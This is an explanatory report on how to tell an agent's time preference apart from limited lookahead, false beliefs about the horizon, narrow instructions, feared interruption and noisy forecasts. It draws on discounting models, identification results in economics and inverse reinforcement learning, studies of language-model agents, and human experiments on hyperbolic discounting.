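# Separating patience from planning competence in agent behavior

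## What is impatience, and what else can look like it?

Intertemporal choice is choice between payoffs that arrive at different times, such as spending a wage or saving it, or taking a job offer today or searching for a better one. Whoever or whatever makes the choice is called an *agent*, which can be a person, a pigeon or a computer program. Economists, psychologists, biologists and computer scientists commonly describe an agent by how steeply it discounts, meaning how much less a payoff counts because it comes later. When an agent keeps taking a small payoff now over a larger one later, people usually conclude that it is impatient.

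Calling an agent impatient is a claim about what it values. But an agent that values a later payoff as much as an early one can still miss the later one because it did not look far enough ahead or wrongly thought that time was running out. The first is a failure of planning and the second a failure of knowledge, and a single action isn't enough to distinguish either from impatience.

*Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) traces the worry that poor foresight can look like impatience back to early economists. Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk suspected in 1889 that people have "inadequate power to imagine" their future wants, and Irving Fisher later listed foresight as a separate cause of impatience. In 1937 Paul Samuelson proposed a model that combined all such causes into one number, the discount rate. Economists adopted the model almost at once, although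 Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people really maximize the sum in it. Frederick and colleagues want to separate the causes again. They use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later outcome, including doubt about whether it will come, and "time preference" for preferring the earlier payoff as such. This report also uses "time preference" in that narrow sense, to mean valuing a payoff less because it comes later, apart from risk, error or instruction.

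### The terms

Write R₀ for the payoff an agent gets on its present move, R₁ for the payoff one step later, and so on. The *discounted return* is

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

where γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a payoff by γ once more. At γ = 1 delay costs nothing and the return is a plain sum. At γ = 0 only the present move counts. Economists more often quote a discount *rate* ρ, with γ = 1/(1 + ρ), so a high rate means a low factor. (Computer scientists sometimes call γ itself the discount rate, which doesn't help.)

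Two other quantities limit how much of the future affects a choice. The *horizon* is the number of steps, or the amount of time or budget, left in the task. It is a property of the task, but the agent can act only on its belief about it. *Lookahead depth* is the number of future steps whose consequences influence the choice. A chess player with forty moves to go who thinks three moves ahead has a horizon of forty and a lookahead depth of three. This player may want to win as much as a grandmaster does, but lacks *planning competence*, the ability to work out which action best serves a given objective over several steps.

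What an agent says can also differ from what its actions imply. Its *stated preference* is what it says or picks when asked directly to choose between sooner and later payoffs. Its *enacted discounting* is the discount factor that would explain its actions if it planned perfectly. An observer can compute this factor even for an agent that plans badly, but the factor then partly measures the bad planning.

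Asking an agent directly about its patience removes most of the need for planning, because the question states the amounts and delays. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave language models a standard questionnaire of this kind and found discount rates three to eight times lower than those of human subjects. The answers were not very stable, though. Reasoning step by step made a smaller model more impatient and a larger one more patient. Such answers may also fail to predict behavior. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, found that language models' answers on 15 preference tests did not consistently predict how they played three games. The tests covered fairness, other players' payoffs and the environment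 rather than time, so this is only indirect evidence about patience.

### Six points now, or ten in three steps

Suppose an agent faces one decision. It can take 6 points now, which ends the task, or wait three steps and collect 10, with nothing in between. Taking the 6 is worth 6. Waiting is worth 10γ³. A perfect planner that maximizes its discounted return therefore takes the 6 only if

10γ³ < 6, that is, γ < ∛0.6 ≈ 0.843.

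At γ = 0.9, 10 points in three steps are worth 7.29 now, so the agent waits. At γ = 0.8, they are worth 5.12, so the agent takes the 6 points available now. The agent's choice switches at a discount rate of about 18.6% a step, the rate at which 6 points would grow to 10 in three steps. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) gives the general rule that an agent should wait as long as the reward grows faster than the agent discounts it.

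So an observer who sees an agent take the 6 and assumes that it plans perfectly will conclude that its discount factor is below 0.843. That conclusion is false for the following four agents, which all have γ = 1 and would count 10 points in three steps as worth exactly 10.

- One agent looks only two steps ahead. The 10 sits on the third step, outside its calculation, so it compares 6 with 0.
- Another believes that only two steps remain. It may plan flawlessly, but on its belief the 10 never arrives.
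- Another has an instruction to score as much as possible on this move. Waiting scores nothing on this move, so it takes the 6, as the instruction requires. (An instruction that says exactly what to maximize, and over what period, is a *stated objective*.)
- The last thinks that each step carries some probability h that the task will end before the payoff comes. Waiting is then worth 10(1 − h)³ on average, and the agent takes the 6 if h is above about 16%.

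An agent that fears an early end is hard to tell apart from an impatient one, because 1 − h, its estimated chance of continuing at each step, replaces γ in the calculation. Tannira and Bettencourt note that researchers often interpret the discount factor as this chance. An agent that doesn't care about later rewards can therefore produce the same numbers as one that doesn't expect to receive them. If the risk is real, taking the 6 is also the right decision for an agent with no time preference.

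Causes can also combine. Suppose an agent has a mild time preference, γ = 0.95, and expects a 12% risk at each step. Waiting would be worth 8.57 points with the time preference alone and 6.81 with the risk alone, so neither is enough to make the agent take the 6. Together they reduce the value of waiting to 5.84, so the agent takes the 6. Tannira and Bettencourt show that slower growth of a reward looks the same from outside as faster discounting, so an agent can also look impatient because it underrates the later payoff, expecting 5 points instead of 10.

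Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, built a similar toy task. At every step, a simulated agent could take 4 points or follow a six-step path that paid 1,000 points, all at the end. The agent knew the rules exactly and chose by simulating possible futures to a fixed depth. With the depth set at ten steps, the discount factor determined which option it chose. At 0.4 and below, the agent took the 4s and earned 792 points over 200 steps. At 0.6 and above, it went for the 1,000 every time and earned 33,000 points. But the search had to extend at least seven steps to reach the delayed reward, so with a shallower search the agent would have taken the 4s at any discount factor, even 1.

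The result at a discount factor of 0.5 is odder. The agent wavered between the two policies, which Lamont and colleagues attribute to inaccuracy in the search. The choice should not have been close, because at that factor an endless stream of 4s is worth at most 8 points, while 1,000 points six steps away are worth more than 15. So even with perfect knowledge of its world and a discount factor that the experimenters had set, the agent did not act as a perfect planner with that factor would.

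*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) gave language models a similar choice by adapting the marshmallow test, a classic experiment on children's self-control. At each of 20 steps, a model could claim a reward of 1 and end the episode, or wait for a reward of 2 at the end. The study tested eight models, none of them at the frontier, and they claimed early in about one in six of 84,540 runs. A perfect planner would claim at the very start only if its discount factor were below about 0.966.

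Of the classified reasons that models wrote just before claiming early, 37.4% involved craving or impulse, 34.4% involved weighing pros and cons, and 1.6% showed confusion about the rules. Bogdanov and colleagues treat these texts as expressed reasons rather than causes, which seems right, given that another 10.6% involved fatigue, which models presumably don't feel. The timing of the claims is harder to dismiss. Some models waited past step 14 and then gave up. Perfect planning with any constant discount factor cannot explain those runs, because if a reward of 2 was worth waiting 20 steps for, it was also worth waiting the last five. Prompting a model to play a child rather than an adult also multiplied the odds of claiming at a given step by 8.65. Bogdanov and colleagues allow that such differences may come from objectives induced by the prompt rather than anything intrinsic to the model.

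### Why the mistake matters

Greater capability should reduce an agent's planning errors but won't necessarily change its preferences. If the agent that looks two steps ahead could look one step further, it would see the 10 and wait. An agent with γ = 0.8 would still take the 6 even with unlimited lookahead, if anything more reliably. False beliefs about the time left or the risk of interruption should fade as the agent gets better at reading its situation, but correct ones will stay. An agent that took the 6 because it was instructed to will presumably keep doing so until somebody changes the instruction.

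An evaluator who attributes an agent's choice to impatience could therefore be badly wrong about its successor, which might pursue distant payoffs that the earlier agent valued but could not work out how to reach. This is one reason the question interests people who work on AI safety. As Rios-Sialer and colleagues point out, a short-sighted system poses different risks from one capable of scheming over long periods.

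They also have some evidence that more capable models are better at this kind of planning. They offered 30 models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and in some versions set a deadline that only the six-month option could meet. With that deadline, the six-month option is the sensible choice whatever one's time preference. The small model at the center of their study chose the ten-year option about half the time, apparently because of the order in which the options appeared. Only frontier models chose correctly in 95–100% of cases. A planning error can therefore be mistaken for patience as well as for impatience.

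This shrinkage is expected but not guaranteed, because better information may not lead to better action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often represented the facts and values relevant to a task more reliably than their behavior reflected them.

Designers sometimes deliberately build in impatience that fades as an agent becomes more competent. When a program plans with a faulty model of its world, the model's errors affect its plans more the further ahead it plans. One remedy is to have it plan with a smaller discount factor than the one that defines its goal. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this remedy, along with earlier findings that the best discount factor for planning rises as the model becomes more accurate. An agent built this way could take the 6 while its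 model was poor and wait for the 10 once the model was good, even though its goal stayed the same.

### Discount factors in training

The discount factor γ in an artificial agent's training code may not reflect the agent's patience, because designers can choose it for computational reasons. It is a routine setting in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error to collect numerical rewards, and Tannira and Bettencourt describe it as mostly a matter of computational convenience. For one thing, discounting keeps sums finite. One point per step forever adds up to infinity, but at γ = 0.99 it adds up to 100. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this motive but reject the practice, arguing that the average reward per step is a better objective in tasks without an end. Designers may also lower the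 factor for stability. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a lower factor generally makes the training of neural networks on complicated tasks more stable, even when the objective includes no discounting.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1, which means they don't discount later rewards. A lower value would mainly penalize length, because each step is a step in writing the response. At γ = 0.999, a correct answer that takes 1,000 steps earns about 37% of the full reward. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used this effect deliberately and got shorter answers, with some loss of accuracy when the factor was too low. We can infer little from such a discount about whether the finished model would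 take 6 points sooner over 10 points later.

The discount factor does affect behavior. Naik and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses between 1 point immediately and 2 points after five steps. With common learning algorithms, a low discount factor yields an agent that takes the 1 point. But a trained agent does not always behave as its discount factor implies. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, set the discount factor to 0, which gives future rewards no weight. They had learners play a prisoner's dilemma against their own past selves, so that defecting increased immediate reward and cooperating increased later reward. A learner that optimized only immediate reward should always have defected, but Q-learning, a standard algorithm, sometimes cooperated. Learners inside an outer training loop that periodically replaced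 the worst performers with copies of the best also learned to cooperate with their future selves.

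## Can a discount factor be recovered from actions alone?

An observer cannot recover an agent's discount factor from its actions without adding assumptions. Seeing the agent take 6 points now over 10 in three steps is not enough. Even knowing exactly how often the agent takes each action, in every situation the task can produce, would not be enough. *Identification* is the question of whether unlimited data of this kind would single out one explanation.

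Economists have shown that a discount factor cannot be recovered from actions alone in *dynamic discrete choice* models, which they use to study decisions such as when to replace a machine or leave a market. In these models, an agent picks one of a few options, gets a payoff that depends on its situation and a random shock, and moves to a new situation. The agent plans perfectly and knows the probabilities involved. The observer sees situations and choices but not payoffs. If the observer may adjust the payoffs to match, any discount factor from 0 up to, but not including, 1 fits any choice data perfectly. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, trace this result to Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002).

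The proof starts with an arbitrary discount factor and sets the payoff of one option, the reference, to zero in every situation. The choice frequencies then determine how much more each other option is worth than the reference, counting both its payoff now and its discounted future. (In the usual version of the model, this difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two frequencies.) From these differences one can calculate what every future situation is worth at that discount factor. Subtracting the discounted future from an option's total worth gives its payoff now. This calculation always has an answer, so the data can't rule out any discount factor.

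Suppose a student studies on exactly half of all evenings, and an evening of study makes the next day worth 10 units more. Studying and not studying must be equally attractive to the student, so the unpleasantness of studying must equal its discounted benefit. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the unpleasantness is 9 units, and if γ is 0.5, it is 5. A patient student who hates studying therefore behaves exactly like an impatient one who minds it less. According to Abbring and Daljord, researchers usually respond by fixing the discount factor at a plausible value, such as 0.95, often with little economic justification.

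### Changing the future but not the present

We can measure the student's discount factor if something changes the later benefit of studying without changing how unpleasant it is. Suppose the benefit rises from 10 to 12 before an exam, while an evening of study stays just as unpleasant. The log-odds of studying should then rise by 2γ. If they rise by 1.6, γ = 0.8, and if they don't change, γ = 0. Economists call the assumption that the present payoff stays the same an *exclusion restriction*.

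Abbring and Daljord collect examples from applied work. In one, Americans with a certain type of drug insurance paid 25% of their costs until their yearly spending reached $2,510, then 100% until it reached $5,726. People who look ahead should cut back as they approach $2,510, even though they still pay 25%, while people who ignore the future should change their purchases only after passing it. In another example, drivers bought gasoline more often as they got closer to a reward for accumulated points.

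Abbring and Daljord show that one such restriction may not be enough to determine the discount factor, although many researchers believed it always was. In the student example the later benefit was given, but in most applications the observer has to calculate it, and the result also depends on the discount factor, so the equation for γ can have several solutions. In one of their examples, with three situations and two options, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same data equally well. An agent with the lower factor cares less about the future, but its future varies more, so it can make the same choices. The restriction still helps a great deal, because the number of solutions is finite if one rules out values very close to 1.

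Some decisions give a single discount factor. Rust studied how Harold Zurcher, who managed a fleet of buses, decided when to replace their engines. A new engine resets the mileage to zero, so the future after a replacement is the same however worn the old engine was, and the equation has only one solution. This requires two mileages at which running a bus costs the same, which Abbring and Daljord consider questionable in this case. A known last period can also help. Choices in that period depend only on the payoffs, since there is no future to consider, and therefore reveal them. If the payoffs don't change over time, choices one period earlier then reveal the discount factor.

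Some decisions contain no information about patience. If a firm can enter and leave a market for free, it should maximize profit in each period, whatever its discount factor. Measuring patience therefore requires a task in which present actions change future opportunities.

Later work varies the assumptions. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) considers agents that give extra weight to the present on top of ordinary discounting. These agents have two unknown discount factors, and identifying both takes at least two exclusion restrictions. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) instead uses restrictions that economic theory places on the shape of the payoff function.

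These models can't separate patience from planning competence because they assume that the agent plans perfectly. When the student's response to the exam is 1.6 instead of 2, the model attributes the whole shortfall to discounting. A student who doesn't discount (γ = 1) but accounts for only 80% of the extra benefit would also have a response of 1.6.

### Splitting an agent into goals and planning

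Computer scientists call the inference from behavior to goals *inverse reinforcement learning*. Its methods need a rule for how goals turn into actions, and most assume perfect planning, perhaps with random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without knowing this rule. They describe an agent as a *reward function* paired with a *planner*. The reward function assigns a value to each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into a *policy*, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. All of the agent's skill, biases and blind spots belong to the planner.

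Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because some planner ignores the reward function and produces that policy regardless. Watching the agent in more tasks does not necessarily help, since a strange enough planner can also account for its behavior in those tasks.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out absurd planners like this one, and makes the problem worse. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to reproduce the policy, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Some absurd explanations come very close to that minimum, because they consist of that program and a few extra lines of code.

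One of these explanations combines a greedy planner, which considers only the reward of the present step, with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else. This pair reproduces any behavior. Under this explanation, an agent that waits three steps for 10 points ignores the future and gets a reward for each step of waiting. A preference for simplicity doesn't rule this out, because the explanation that a person would accept is longer, since it must also specify how strong each of the agent's biases is and when it applies. It also doesn't rule out an agent that wants the opposite and plans as badly as possible, because that adds only two minus signs to the program.

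Parts of this argument are informal. What counts as a short program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, with mostly qualitative support. The theorem about compatibility is therefore solid, while the case against simplicity is strong but not conclusive. They also don't think inference is hopeless, since people routinely judge one another's goals and mistakes and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what reasonable goals and planning look like, and that an observer has to start with such assumptions because they can't be learned from behavior alone.

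### Assuming a discount factor that is slightly wrong

Suppose an observer assumes that the agent plans perfectly, picks a discount factor and infers the rewards. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proved that with a wrong discount factor, standard methods can't guarantee rewards that favor the same actions as the true ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) found that these methods can't guarantee even nearly correct results, however small the error in the discount factor, although Skalse and Abate had supposed in 2022 that a nearly correct factor would be enough for that.

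A three-state example of theirs shows why, here with numbers added. An agent can go straight to a goal for 6 points or take a detour of two steps. Compare two possible reward functions for the detour:

- 0 points on the first step and 10 on the second
- 90 points on the first step and −90 on the second

At γ = 0.9, both versions of the detour are worth 9, since 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and 90 − 0.9 × 90 = 9. The agent takes the detour either way, so an observer can't tell from its behavior which version is true. At γ = 0.95, the first version is worth 9.5 and the second only 4.5, so the agent should take the detour in the first case and go straight in the second. An observer who gets the discount factor wrong by 0.05 can therefore infer rewards that lead to the wrong route.

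Skalse and Abate measure the error as a distance between two reward functions, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically, 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated, and 1 means that they rank all policies in opposite order. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the standard methods can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. A wrong assumption about how random the agent's choices are doesn't have this effect.

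This is a worst-case result, so one bad pair of reward functions is enough to produce it. An observer might reasonably dismiss a gain of 90 followed by a loss of 90 as far-fetched, and Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards could remove some of the problem. The problem disappears if only one transition in the task carries a reward, but only because the discount factor then does not affect which policy is best.

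Wrong assumptions about the effects of actions are as damaging as a wrong discount factor. If an observer assumes that the agent that believes only two steps remain knows the true horizon, the observer has the wrong model of how the agent planned and may attribute the difference in behavior to the agent's values. Dropping the assumption of a constant discount rate doesn't help either. Many studies suggest that people discount *hyperbolically*, meaning that their discount rate falls as the delay grows. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that the behavior of agents with non-constant rates generally reveals too little about their rewards to identify the best policy.

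### Patient agents that should act impatiently

An agent with no time preference can act impatiently because it makes the best use of poor information, not only because its planning is defective. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2022) study a perfectly patient agent that has to estimate what future payoffs will be worth to it. They call the resulting behavior *as-if discounting*.

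Let u be the true value of a payoff t steps away. The agent imagines the payoff and gets a noisy impression of it,

s = u + ε,

where the error ε averages zero and has variance σ²ₜ. The agent also knows from experience that payoffs of this kind average μ, with variance σ²ᵤ. A sensible estimate lies between the impression and the average, and it should lie closer to whichever is more reliable. If both the errors and the payoffs follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives the estimate

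μ + D(t)(s − μ), with D(t) = σ²ᵤ / (σ²ᵤ + σ²ₜ) = 1 / (1 + σ²ₜ/σ²ᵤ).

D(t) is the weight on the impression. It is 1 when the impression is exact and approaches 0 when it is mostly noise. Gabaix and Laibson's key assumption is that more distant payoffs are harder to imagine. If the variance of the error grows in proportion to the delay, so that σ²ₜ = σ²t, then

D(t) = 1 / (1 + αt), with α = σ²/σ²ᵤ.

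The impressions are right on average, so when μ = 0 the agent's average estimate of a payoff u is D(t) × u. This is the formula for a hyperbolic discounter, even though the agent values the future as much as the present.

This mechanism applies to a version of the choice between 6 and 10 in which the agent sees the 6 clearly but has to estimate the later payoff. With α = 0.1, D(3) is about 0.77, so the agent values the 10 at 7.7 on average and usually waits. With α = 0.3, D(3) is about 0.53, so the average estimate falls to 5.3 and the agent usually takes the 6. Its usual choice switches at α = 2/9, or about 0.22. An agent that reads "10 points" on a screen has much less to estimate, so the mechanism should matter most where the agent has to work out what waiting will bring.

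As-if discounting differs from a real time preference when the average payoff, μ, isn't zero. In Gabaix and Laibson's example, μ = 1, α = 0.1, and D is one half for payoffs ten steps away. At that distance, the agent on average values a payoff of 3 at 2, a payoff of 0.5 at 0.75, and a loss of 1 at 0. Every estimate moves toward the average payoff, so below-average payoffs look better from a distance. An ordinary discounter would shrink all three toward zero and would never value 0.5 at more than 0.5.

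The theory makes other testable predictions. An agent should act more patiently when it has more experience with a kind of decision or more time to think about it. It will also change its mind as a payoff approaches and becomes clearer, but it won't want to commit itself in advance, because it expects its later judgment to be better. Not wanting to commit distinguishes it from hyperbolic discounters who foresee their changes of mind and want to prevent them, but not from those who fail to foresee them, as Gabaix and Laibson acknowledge.

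A related result concerns the remedy for faulty world models mentioned earlier, planning with a lowered discount factor. Jiang and colleagues analyzed in 2015 when it helps. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, extend the analysis by splitting the loss from imperfect planning into two parts:

V_best − V_actual = (V_best − V_short) + (V_short − V_actual)

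V_best is the value of the best policy in the real world. V_short is the value of the policy that an agent with a perfect model would choose if it planned with a lower discount factor. V_actual is the value of the policy the agent actually follows, planning with that lower factor and a flawed model. The difference V_best − V_short is the loss from shortsighted planning, which shrinks as the planning discount factor rises. The difference V_short − V_actual is the loss from the flawed model, which shrinks as the agent collects data but can grow when the agent plans further ahead. With a poor model, the total loss can be lowest at a short horizon.

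Suppose an agent can take 6 points now or follow one of many three-step paths. Each path actually yields 4 points, but the agent's estimates are off by several points in either direction. If it plans with γ = 1, it gives up the 6 points whenever any path seems to yield more than 6, which will happen often when there are many paths. If it plans with γ = 0.8, a path has to seem to yield more than 11.7, so it makes this mistake less often. But it would also turn down a path that really yielded 10.

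Making such an agent look further ahead, without improving its model, could lower its score. The effect also depends on the task. Lefebvre and Durand note that if actions don't influence what happens next, an agent that ignores the future loses nothing. Above some discount factor, the best policy in a finite world stops changing. In the choice between 6 and 10 that point is 0.843, so a perfect planner would wait whether its discount factor was 0.85 or 1, and an observer couldn't tell which from that decision.

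### Cutting the future off is not discounting it

A short lookahead and a low discount factor both reduce the influence of later payoffs, and it's tempting to treat one as a version of the other. They are mathematically different. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, prove that no discount factor between 0 and 1 can reproduce the weights of a planner that adds up rewards for a fixed number of steps and then stops. Such a planner gives a weight of exactly zero to everything beyond its limit. A discount factor above zero, raised to any power, is still above zero. (At γ = 0 the two do coincide, with a planner that considers only the present move.)

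An experimenter can use this to try to distinguish the two agents. At γ = 0.8, a payoff three steps away has a weight of 0.512, so a large enough payoff will outweigh an immediate 6. For a planner that stops after two steps, no payoff on the third step is large enough. The proposition is about weights, though, and different weights often lead to the same action. Both agents take the 6 when the later payoff is 10, so no amount of data from that one choice would distinguish them.

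However, many planners assign some value to what lies beyond their lookahead limit. A chess player who calculates three moves ahead still judges whether the resulting position looks good. Kim and colleagues' model includes such a judgment, which they call a critic. If the critic is perfectly accurate, lookahead depth makes no difference on average. Even a planner with only a rough sense that something valuable lies on the third step may respond to a larger payoff there, much as a discounter would.

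### Tests that separate the causes

In the earlier choice between 6 points now and 10 in three steps, the four patient agents from the previous section and two others all take the 6. Each has only one reason for doing so, and only the discounting agent has a time preference.

- *Discounting*: the agent has γ = 0.8.
- *Short lookahead*: it looks two steps ahead and has no critic.
- *Wrong horizon*: it believes that two steps remain.
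- *Narrow instruction*: its instruction is to score as much as possible on this move.
- *Feared interruption*: it expects a 20% risk at each step that the task will end.
- *Noisy forecasts*: it estimates later payoffs as in Gabaix and Laibson's model, with μ = 0 and α = 0.3.

The table lists five changes to the task and how each agent should respond to each one. A test can't separate two causes that appear in the same cell.

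| Change to the task | Agents that now choose the later payoff | Agents that still choose the 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the later payoff to 100 | Discounting, feared interruption, noisy forecasts | Short lookahead, wrong horizon, narrow instruction |
| Show that three steps remain | Wrong horizon | Discounting, short lookahead, narrow instruction, feared interruption, noisy forecasts |
| Restate the objective as total points over the whole task | Narrow instruction, and discounting if the agent adopts the objective | Short lookahead, wrong horizon, feared interruption, noisy forecasts, and discounting if the agent keeps its own preference |
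| Supply the computed totals: 6 for taking, 10 for waiting | Short lookahead, wrong horizon, feared interruption, noisy forecasts | Discounting, narrow instruction |
| Delay both payoffs by two more steps | Noisy forecasts | Discounting, short lookahead, wrong horizon, feared interruption |

Raising the payoff to 100 changes the future payoff but not the present one, which makes it what economists call an exclusion restriction. The discounting agent now values waiting at 51.2, so it waits. The two-step planner still compares 6 with 0, so it doesn't. But the agent that fears an interruption also values waiting at 51.2, and the noisy forecaster values it at 52.6 on average. Finding the exact payoff at which each of these agents switches would barely help, because it is 11.7 points for both the discounting agent and the agent that fears an interruption, and 11.4 for the forecaster.

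Moving the 10 forward to the second step would not distinguish the two agents, because both would wait for it. The reward would then be within the two-step planner's horizon, and the discounting agent would value it at 6.4.

Showing the step count corrects only a false belief about the horizon, as long as the display gives no other information. If it also guarantees that the task will run to the end, it removes the fear of interruption, and the test no longer separates that fear from a wrong horizon. If it shows that 10 points will arrive on the third step, it reveals a reward that the two-step planner does not look far enough ahead to find.

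A more basic problem with restating the objective is that an obedient agent may set aside its own time preference and maximize total points because someone asked it to. If an agent waits after the restatement, either a narrow instruction or discounting could have caused its earlier choice. If it still takes the 6, it may have failed to work out how to meet the objective or declined to adopt it.

Giving the agent the totals comes closest to separating its values from its competence and beliefs, because it no longer has to plan or forecast. However, this method doesn't distinguish a time preference from an instruction to consider only the current move. It also requires the agent to trust the figures, and an agent that considers an interruption possible may not. The experimenter also has to make the delay clear to the agent, because an agent that sees only the numbers 6 and 10 may pick the larger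 one regardless of how patient it is.

The last test relies on the shape of hyperbolic discounting. With both payoffs two steps further away, the agent with γ = 0.8 values the earlier one at 3.84 and the later one at 3.28, so it keeps its preference. The noisy forecaster values them at 3.75 and 4 on average and switches. A real hyperbolic discounter with the same curve would switch too, and supplying the totals would separate those two. (The narrow instruction makes no prediction here, because neither option pays anything on this move.)

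If each agent has a single cause and takes the information at face value, each of the six produces a different pattern of answers across the five tests. Real agents may have several causes at once. The agent from the previous section with both a mild time preference and a feared interruption takes the 6 only because the two combine. It would therefore wait if it either adopted the restated objective or trusted the supplied totals. No single cause in the table produces both answers, but an experimenter who ran only one of these two tests would attribute the whole effect to the cause that test removed.

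## How have experiments on people and animals separated the two?

Experimenters can control much of what an outside observer has to assume. They can remove the delay from a choice while keeping the arithmetic, fix what every outcome is worth, or make a delay easier to notice without making it shorter. Researchers have tried the first two on people and the third mainly on monkeys. In each case, error explained a good part of what had looked like impatience, though not always all of it.

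### Discounting without any delay

People's answers to questions about delayed money usually follow the hyperbolic pattern, in which discount rates fall as the delay grows. Suppose someone would accept $45 now instead of $50 in a month. At that rate, money delayed by a year would lose 72% of its value. If the same person would accept $15 now instead of $50 in seven years, the loss is only 16% a year. Economists have mostly explained the pattern by preferences or temptation.

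In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) tested whether the pattern could instead come from the difficulty of the question. They gave 500 online participants two sets of 18 tasks, in random order. In one set, participants chose between a later payment of $40 to $52 and each of a list of earlier payments, which fell by $2 per row. The row at which a participant switched showed what the later payment was worth to them. The delays ran from a week to seven years, and the payments were hypothetical.

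The other set used what Enke and colleagues call *atemporal mirrors*, in which "$50 in 12 months" became "$50 shrunk 12 times" and each shrinking removed 4% of what was left. Participants received any winnings from this set immediately, however many shrinkings the question mentioned. Time preference was therefore irrelevant, and the right answers depended only on arithmetic: $48.00 for one shrinking, $30.64 for 12 and $1.62 for 84. Any other answer could only lose the participant money.

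The hyperbolic pattern appeared anyway. Participants undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued payments that shrank many times. With real delays, the implied annual discount rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year. In the mirrors, it fell by 4.8 points for each additional 12 shrinkings, so the decline was 86% as strong. (Slightly different figures in an appendix table would make it 89%.) This comparison uses only the set that each person saw first, to keep one set from influencing the other.

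The 86% refers to how fast the discount rate declines, not to how much people discount. Enke and colleagues chose the 4%, so the overall steepness of the mirror answers doesn't measure anyone's patience. A participant could strongly dislike waiting, and the hyperbolic shape of their answers could still come from bad arithmetic.

Economists often use this shape to estimate *present bias*, the extra weight people put on the present. They express it as a number β that multiplies every later payoff, so β = 1 means no bias. When Enke and colleagues applied the standard estimation to the mirror answers, they got β = 0.85, even though every payment was immediate. The answers about real delays gave 0.77.

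A mirror task may not be difficult in the same way as the question it imitates. It requires repeated multiplication, which most people do badly, whereas a person choosing between $40 now and $50 in a year may never multiply anything and may just think about what the money is for. The mirror task also leaves out difficulties that arise only with a real delay, such as working out how much one minds waiting. The two tasks could therefore produce the same curve for different reasons.

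Enke and colleagues reply that the same people make similar choices about mirrors and delays. Across 18,000 decisions, the value a person gave to a mirror correlated at 0.34 with the value they gave to the matching delay, after allowing for the length of the delay. That correlation explains only about 12% of the variation, but it is roughly as high as the one other researchers found when they asked people the same questions about delayed money several months apart.

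This reply is good but not conclusive, because both tasks used the same kind of list. Someone who ignored the number of shrinkings and always switched near the middle row would undervalue $50 shrunk once and overvalue $50 shrunk 84 times. The same habit would distort their answers about delays, so the two sets of answers would correlate. At 84 shrinkings the right answer lies below the lowest row, so participants could only err upward. If this is what happened, repeated discounting may not be what causes the errors. The answers would still not measure time preference, which is the main point, but the result might not apply to choices made without lists. Enke and colleagues note that a different method, in which people divide a budget between two dates, often gives a β close to 1.

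The other treatments don't use mirrors. In one, 645 people made choices about delayed money, answering some lists twice, and said after each list how certain they were that their answer reflected what the payment was worth to them. Where people were fully certain and gave the same answer both times, the decline in the discount rate was only a tenth as strong as in the other decisions. Another 500 people chose between food delivery vouchers that they could actually receive, and uncertainty was again correlated with the hyperbolic pattern. Confident people might have different preferences, which could explain these correlations, but the link also holds between decisions the same person felt sure and unsure about.

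The pattern was also stronger when the questions were harder. For 302 further participants, Enke and colleagues wrote either the payments or the delays as arithmetic expressions, so that $40 became "$(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12". The discount rate fell by 8.8 points a year instead of 6.9. These participants also had only 25 seconds per list, so time pressure may account for some of the difference.

The results still showed one sign of present bias. If people have a special preference for immediate money, they should become more patient when both payments are delayed by the same amount. Delaying both by four to six months did lower the implied annual discount rate, by 4.2 points. The corresponding change to the mirrors, adding the same number of shrinkings to both options, raised the rate by 3.8 points. Errors of this kind push the rate in the opposite direction, so they can't cause the effect. The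 effect is much smaller than the present bias one would infer from the shape of the curve, but it is the part most likely to be a preference.

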